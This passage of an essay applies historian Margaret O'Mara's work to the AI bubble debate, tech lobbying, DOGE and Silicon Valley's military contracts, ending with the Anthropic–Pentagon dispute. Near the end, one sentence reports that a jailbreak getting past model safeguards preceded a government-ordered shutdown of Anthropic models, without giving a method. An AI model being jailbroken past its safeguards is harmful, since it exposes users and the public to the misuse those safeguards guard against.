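She also thinks that a crash makes room for new companies, and her best example is Google. It started in 1998 and had $25 million in venture capital before the dot-com market collapsed. After the collapse, it could hire engineers who would have been too expensive a year or two earlier and buy computers from companies that had gone out of business. In Marketplace's *What Silicon Valley’s boom-and-bust history tells us about its latest slowdown* (2022), she was careful not to call this a happy story, since many people lost their jobs. Good ideas can also succeed after the companies that tried them too early have failed. O'Mara now buys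 her dog food online, the business that made Pets.com a symbol of dot-com folly.

Her history is less useful for predicting the next boom. According to the subheading of her February 2023 essay, most of the forces that could end the slump "start with the government." ChatGPT had come out about two months earlier, and private spending on AI turned out to matter much more, although public research had helped make the technology possible. The AI boom also took off while American interest rates were at their highest in two decades, so low rates can't explain how it began. O'Mara allowed for this, writing in the same essay that other factors have sometimes mattered more than economic conditions.

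### Is AI a bubble?

As O'Mara describes it, a boom can include real products and still end in a crash. Some other scholars say outright that this will happen to AI. In the fall of 2025, Tech Brew asked the historians David Sicilia and Lee Vinsel and the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who studies bubbles, about AI for *What history tells us about an AI bubble*. All three thought AI was in a bubble. Odlyzko reasoned that investors can't judge the value of such a new technology and are usually too optimistic.

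Vinsel suspected that the AI bubble was already deflating. More than a year later, OpenAI's quarterly revenue has more than doubled, so he was at least early, although rising sales don't prove that investors have paid a sensible price.

People who doubt that AI is a bubble have some good arguments. Horowitz told Streitfeld that an early internet company could reach only the few people who were online, whereas an AI program is useful to its first customer. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that the leading AI companies have business models and profits, which is true of Microsoft and Google but not of OpenAI. Horowitz also argued that nobody talks about a bubble while they are in one, but Fed chair Alan Greenspan warned of "irrational exuberance" in 1996, more than three years before the dot-com crash.

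The claim that AI lacks paying customers is no longer a strong reason to call it a bubble. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* described revenue from AI software as "quite limited" in December 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together reported about $27 billion in revenue, although they counted it differently.

The amount of spending is harder to defend. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Big Tech would spend about $3 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2028 and that the companies' own cash would cover only half, leaving about $1.5 trillion to come from lenders and outside investors (Michigan Public, 2025). In the same report, the analyst Luria warned that if growth in AI merely steadied, companies would soon have too many data centers and lenders would lose money. EconoFact describes a precedent from 1873, when heavily indebted railroads went bankrupt, caused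 a large New York bank to fail and set off a financial panic.

EconoFact also describes a milder ending that seems at least as likely. AI could be very useful to the economy while competition keeps prices too low for its developers to earn back what they spent. Investors would lose money, but most AI users would do fine.

### What a crash would leave behind

The dot-com crash ruined many of the companies that had laid fiber-optic cable, but others still use the cable. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar finds the same pattern with railroads, electricity and telecommunications. Investors lost money, but the public benefited because the owners couldn't keep all the gains. He doubts that AI will repeat the pattern.

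One reason for doubt is that better AI chips usually appear within a few years, while fiber can last for decades. The buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips, but they are only part of the cost. Much more physical investment is also at risk this time. Odlyzko told Transformer, for *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, that the dot-com companies built some warehouses, but nothing like today's giant data centers.

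Google benefited from the dot-com crash because it had cash when its competitors had none. In an AI crash, the companies with cash would probably be Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, provided they hadn't borrowed too much. Their other businesses would carry on. Streitfeld observes that building data centers hasn't hurt Amazon's toothpaste sales. They could buy chips cheaply from failed competitors and hire their engineers. Start-ups would benefit from cheaper computing, but many would have to rent it from the same companies. O'Mara's history of busts suggests that newcomers gain from them, but an AI bust could strengthen Big Tech more than the boom has.

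## Tech companies and Washington: lobbying, military work, Musk and DOGE

O'Mara has studied Silicon Valley and politics together for more than 20 years. For most of that time, the combination puzzled people, and they asked her what the story was. She told the Scholars Strategy Network that by 2021 nobody asked anymore, because so many political stories had become technology stories.

### From Reagan to Biden

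O'Mara says the industry's leaders have changed parties twice. She told KQED in 2025 that during the Reagan years Republicans offered low taxes, and enough northern Californians worked in Washington to argue for the chipmakers against their Japanese competitors. In the 1990s social conservatism became more prominent in the Republican Party, while Bill Clinton and Al Gore, who were business-friendly centrists, courted internet companies. O'Mara was on Gore's staff at the time, but only "in the room next to the room where that was happening," as she joked in *Musk brought Silicon Valley mindset to Trump's Washington* (Gulf Today, 2025), a reprinted Los Angeles Times column.

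*The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and drawing on *The Code*, describes how politicians offered tech companies tax breaks, subsidies and visas for skilled workers because they wanted economic growth and campaign money. The companies were worried about Japan, taxes and internet regulation, so they hired lobbyists and gave to campaigns.

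Silicon Valley and Washington were closest under Barack Obama. His 2008 campaign opened a Palo Alto office full of Stanford students and hired Chris Hughes, one of Facebook's founders. O'Mara recalls that when Obama visited Facebook for a town hall in April 2011, the big question beforehand was whether he would wear a hoodie or Mark Zuckerberg would wear a suit. She says the relationship soured in 2016. By then the posts that did best on Facebook were often the ones that made people angry, which suited Donald Trump's campaign well. Hillary Clinton's campaign was still using Facebook much as Obama had in 2008.

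Joe Biden then appointed prominent critics of the industry, including Lina Khan as chair of the Federal Trade Commission. His administration brought antitrust cases and supported union drives at some technology companies. O'Mara says this drove a handful of very powerful and vocal leaders to the Republicans.

Trump's own Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook two months later, so antitrust can't be the whole reason for the change. Unions may have mattered more, since only Biden's side supported them. The change was also greater among bosses than among workers. The Benton Institute's *'The Terror Is Real'* notes that the industry's employees gave overwhelmingly to Democrats.

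### The growth of lobbying

In August 2024 O'Mara and the journalist Brody Mullins discussed tech lobbying on the Center for Humane Technology podcast episode *Tech's Big Money Campaign is Getting Pushback* (2024). According to the episode's description, technology had become the second-biggest lobbying power in Washington within the previous ten years. Facebook spent about $200,000 on federal lobbying in 2009, and its parent company, Meta, spent $24.4 million in 2024.

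Other companies had spent as much before. AT&T spent $27.4 million in 2006 and $16.5 million in 2007, according to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. The 2006 figure is more than Meta spent in 2024, even before adjusting for inflation. Mullins said on the podcast that AT&T had a $100 million lobbying budget in 2006 and 2007, but the Center could not verify this and published a correction with the OpenSecrets figures. The difference with Big Tech is that several companies now spend heavily at once. They don't always want the same thing, as O'Mara pointed out in 2021, so they sometimes lobby against each other.

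The official figures also leave out a good deal. Tech Policy Press' *The Tech Money Machine* blames Meta for the failure of a children's online safety bill in the House in 2024, and says the company funded civil society groups that looked independent. In the last weeks of the session, Meta also announced a $10 billion data center in Louisiana, the home state of the two House leaders who controlled the bill. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove much, since companies plan data centers long in advance. Some civil liberties groups also opposed the bill for their own reasons.

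Money seems to help companies least in local politics. The American Prospect's *Silicon Valley Needs Washington After All* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, as much as in all of 2025.

### Techno-optimism and the tech leaders' case

O'Mara thinks a fairly constant belief lies behind the changes of party. In *The Church of Techno-Optimism*, a 2019 New York Times op-ed, she described it as "the belief that technology and technologists are building the future" and that everyone else, including government, needs to catch up. She did not consider it liberal, conservative or libertarian.

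O'Mara traces Silicon Valley's language back to Washington. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, science adviser to Presidents Roosevelt and Truman, wrote *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the report that led to the huge postwar spending on research. By 1963 David Packard, the Hewlett-Packard co-founder who became deputy secretary of defense in 1969, was giving much of the credit for progress since the Depression to innovation without bureaucratic interference.

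The best-known recent version is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in 2023. Ashcroft, in *Techno-optimists will doom us all*, quotes its claim that more technology can solve any material problem. Andreessen argues that an economy is too complicated to plan centrally, and that markets do better because they use what many separate people know. He also writes that slowing down AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented. His list of enemies includes bureaucracy, tech ethics, and trust and safety, the industry's name for the work of protecting users.

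O'Mara told KQED that the manifesto also blames diversity programs and employees who organize. Andreessen's point about central planning is good, but it doesn't contradict her history, in which the government bought from competing companies and nobody planned the result. His own career fits that history. He co-founded Netscape, which grew out of Mosaic, a browser he had helped write at a federally funded computing center at the University of Illinois. The claim about AI and lives is more serious, and her history can't settle it, because the answer depends on how many people a delay would harm and how many a dangerous system would harm.

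O'Mara has some sympathy for tech leaders' irritation with Congress. They feel that they built products people love, and that lawmakers who don't understand those products now want to regulate them. She told KQED that the complaint was fair and that members of Congress had shown "deep ignorance about technology" many times. Her favorite example is a 2018 hearing at which Senator Orrin Hatch, whom she misremembers as Chuck Grassley, asked Zuckerberg how Facebook made money. Zuckerberg answered that it ran ads. Still, ignorance in Congress is at least as good a reason to hire people who understand technology as to leave companies alone.

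### The 2025 inauguration and the Gilded Age

At Trump's second inauguration, in January 2025, the heads of several Big Tech companies had places near the president. *A new Gilded Age?* (Fea, 2025) quotes the historian Joshua Zeitz, who put the technology billionaires' companies at roughly one-fifth of the value of the American stock market. O'Mara told KQED that the executives' attendance was unusual even by the standards of the late nineteenth century, because John Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie did not attend William McKinley's inauguration.

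Those who stayed away were still involved in politics. Rockefeller's Standard Oil gave about $250,000 to McKinley's 1896 campaign, a huge sum then. The main change in 2025 was that the president wanted everyone to see his rich friends, and they were willing.

O'Mara has often compared the present with the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century era of railroad and oil fortunes, and her alma mater's *Northwestern Magazine* titled a feature on her *America's New Gilded Age*. In 2021 she told the Scholars Strategy Network that growth had not been so concentrated at the top since then. In *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses*, Krugman compares the five richest Americans of 1918 with the 15 richest of 2025, tripling the number because the population had more than tripled. The 2025 group is richer, both as a share of national wealth and relative to the economy. He also cites a New York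 Times finding that 300 billionaires supplied 19% of political contributions in the 2024 election, though many of them have no connection to technology.

The historian Gabriel Winant thinks the comparison is misleading. In *The New Gilded Age* he accepts the point about inequality, but argues that the economy of the first Gilded Age could not get enough workers, while today's economy pushes them out. This matters for O'Mara's hope that reform will follow, as it did around 1900. Workers can strike and win when employers badly need them. If AI makes many workers easier to replace, they will have less power to demand reform.

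When KQED's host asked O'Mara which label fit the new alliance, she rejected "technocracy," which to her means bringing experts into institutions, as Franklin Roosevelt did with his advisers in the 1930s. She also did not consider the alliance truly libertarian, since the administration was banning words from government websites and trying to steer society.

O'Mara was also wary of the term "techno-fascism." The historian Janis Mimura uses it for Japanese-occupied Manchuria in the 1930s, where technocrats built large bureaucracies and merged public and private power to force industrial growth. O'Mara thought the American movement was too hostile to bureaucracy to fit the term. In her view, it combined techno-optimism with suspicion of government officials, with positions ranging from wanting to escape the state to wanting to fix it with Silicon Valley's methods.

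Sharon Weinberger, editor in chief of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Silicon Valley was never pacifist; it just followed the customers* (2026) that the industry's values never changed. In 2013 Andreessen wanted Beijing to be "another Silicon Valley." China later shut out many American technology companies, and the Pentagon became one of the world's largest customers for AI. O'Mara sees business and ideology as "all bound up together." Weinberger's explanation works well for companies that sell weapons or cloud computing to the government, but less well for Andreessen's quarrel with diversity programs, which had little to do with finding customers.

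### Musk and DOGE

Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump, and then led DOGE. Trump created DOGE on his first day back in office by taking over the United States Digital Service. Obama had set up that office in 2014, after the government's health insurance website crashed, so that engineers could improve public services. Control of the office passed from people who wanted to fix government with Silicon Valley's methods to people who mostly wanted less government.

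DOGE's young engineers searched sensitive databases, slept in government buildings and gutted whole agencies. Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman from California, objected to two of its cuts. In *Rep. Peters on DOGE breaking our government*, he writes that Musk fired 3,400 Forest Service workers just after the Los Angeles fires. Musk also fired new employees still on probation, who Peters thought were the most up to date on AI, even though the technologists running DOGE believed government didn't understand technology.

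In March 2025, O'Mara told the Los Angeles Times that DOGE reflected Silicon Valley's faith that technology will improve things "even if there might be some collateral damage along the way," and its belief that smart people go into business while government is wasteful and corrupt. She added that Musk and Trump were both very good at getting attention and had "a kind of shamelessness" that helped them.

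Musk had some reason to trust his methods, since Twitter kept running after he bought it in 2022 and cut most of its staff. But an interruption in government services can do more harm than an outage at a social network. Los Angeles Times' *Trump is cheering Elon Musk now* (2025) cites a February 2025 poll in which 58% of Americans worried that Musk's actions could delay Social Security and other federal payments.

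Wanting a smaller government was not new either. Gore, O'Mara's former boss, ran a program in the 1990s that helped cut more than 300,000 federal jobs. The cuts took years, and Congress passed a law to pay employees who agreed to leave. O'Mara's account therefore explains DOGE's speed and carelessness better than its aim.

DOGE did not achieve that aim. During the campaign Musk talked of cutting at least $2 trillion, but federal spending rose in the 2025 fiscal year. Much of the budget goes to Social Security, Medicare and interest on the debt, and firing office staff does not reduce those costs.

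Musk left at the end of May 2025. The New York Times' *Why Donald Trump's 'tech bro' Elon Musk had to go* (2025) recounts that Trump gave him a golden key to the White House and said Musk was "really not leaving." Within a week the two men were insulting each other in public. In November Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former partner at Andreessen's firm, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central organization, although its mandate had eight months left.

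### The return to military work

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying that the company "should not be in the business of war," the Modern War Institute reported. They objected to Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the Pentagon read drone images. That October, *Antiwar Movement Spreads Among Tech Workers* (Horgan, 2018) described protests at other companies too. The same month, O'Mara published an op-ed in The New York Times, *Silicon Valley Can't Escape the Business of War*, whose title echoed the employees' letter.

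History supports her, since a missile maker was the Valley's largest employer through the 1980s. In a passage from *The Code* that the Bulletin quotes, she describes a Palo Alto where people cared only about the founders of Google and Facebook, or at most about Apple's two Steves in their garage. But a history of military work doesn't oblige companies to continue it, and Google did let its Maven contract lapse. The work continued at Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and Anthropic, and Maven is now a permanent military program. In 2025, Google dropped its ban on using AI for weapons.

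The Pentagon had to change how it buys to attract these companies. During the Cold War it was chipmakers' most important customer. By the 2010s, according to Lauren Dailey, a purchasing specialist at the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, it was not an important buyer there, even as a minority customer. Dailey's solution was to use an old kind of contract called an "other transaction," which is exempt from most purchasing rules. A 2016 law let a company that built a successful prototype under such a contract go straight to production without competing again. The Pentagon made about 1,700 of these agreements in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. They are fast, but Frank Kendall, a former Pentagon purchasing chief, told the Bulletin that they carry a risk of corruption and badly written contracts.

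Reason's *The Pentagon is eating Silicon Valley* (2026) says in its subheading that military money is drawing technology companies away from consumers. That is true of some start-ups but exaggerated for the largest companies. The Bulletin counted $5.8 billion in Pentagon money for nine notable AI companies in the last fiscal year, about 0.6% of the military budget. Anthropic alone took in roughly three times as much from all its customers in the third quarter of 2026. The nine companies increased their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, which suggests they expect the contracts to grow.

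### Anthropic and the Pentagon

For a while, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon allowed on classified networks. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how the relationship between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called this a routine question, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a threat and realized that the military had no substitute for Claude.

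The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. When talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using Claude in military work. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 from OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, but both companies still signed agreements for classified work.

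The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

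The majority's reasoning shows how AI differs from the chips in O'Mara's history. An AI developer can change its model after the sale, whereas Fairchild could not control a chip after delivering it. Michael worried that someone might sabotage a model. But OpenAI and Google can also change their models after a sale, so this difference does not explain why only Anthropic got the label.

Anthropic had leverage over the government at first. Trump had to allow six months to phase Claude out, and the military went on using it in the war with Iran. Anthropic lost most of that leverage when its competitors agreed to take its place. Competition between developers therefore strengthened the government's position. A single dominant developer would have been much harder to replace, which is another reason to share O'Mara's worry about concentration, though she was not discussing this case.

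Anthropic had plenty of other customers, so losing the Pentagon did not do it severe harm. The government did more damage as a regulator. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic shut down its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide three days after their launch. They stayed off for 18 days, until Anthropic agreed to work with the government on safety protocols and to report malicious activity. The American Prospect calls the legal authority for the shutdown contested.

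Security was at least part of the reason. Masnick (2026) reports that the shutdown followed a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the government about it. Some investors' suspicion of government seems to depend on who is running it. Masnick points out that some who had warned that Biden would shut down powerful models cheered when Trump did so.

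The government has also taken stakes in companies. It took 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and in October 2026 Trump announced that taxpayers would get 40% of a new shipyard belonging to Anduril, a weapons start-up. Herbst (2026), in *The Charter*, could find no terms for the shipyard deal, and Anduril says the stake is in a subsidiary. These deals bring the United States a little closer to the merging of public and private power that Mimura described than it was in April 2025, when O'Mara hesitated over the term "techno-fascism". But Manchuria's technocrats had an industrial plan and a large bureaucracy to carry it out. The American Prospect describes only "rule by impulse and deal" in Washington, so most of O'Mara's objection to the term still holds.
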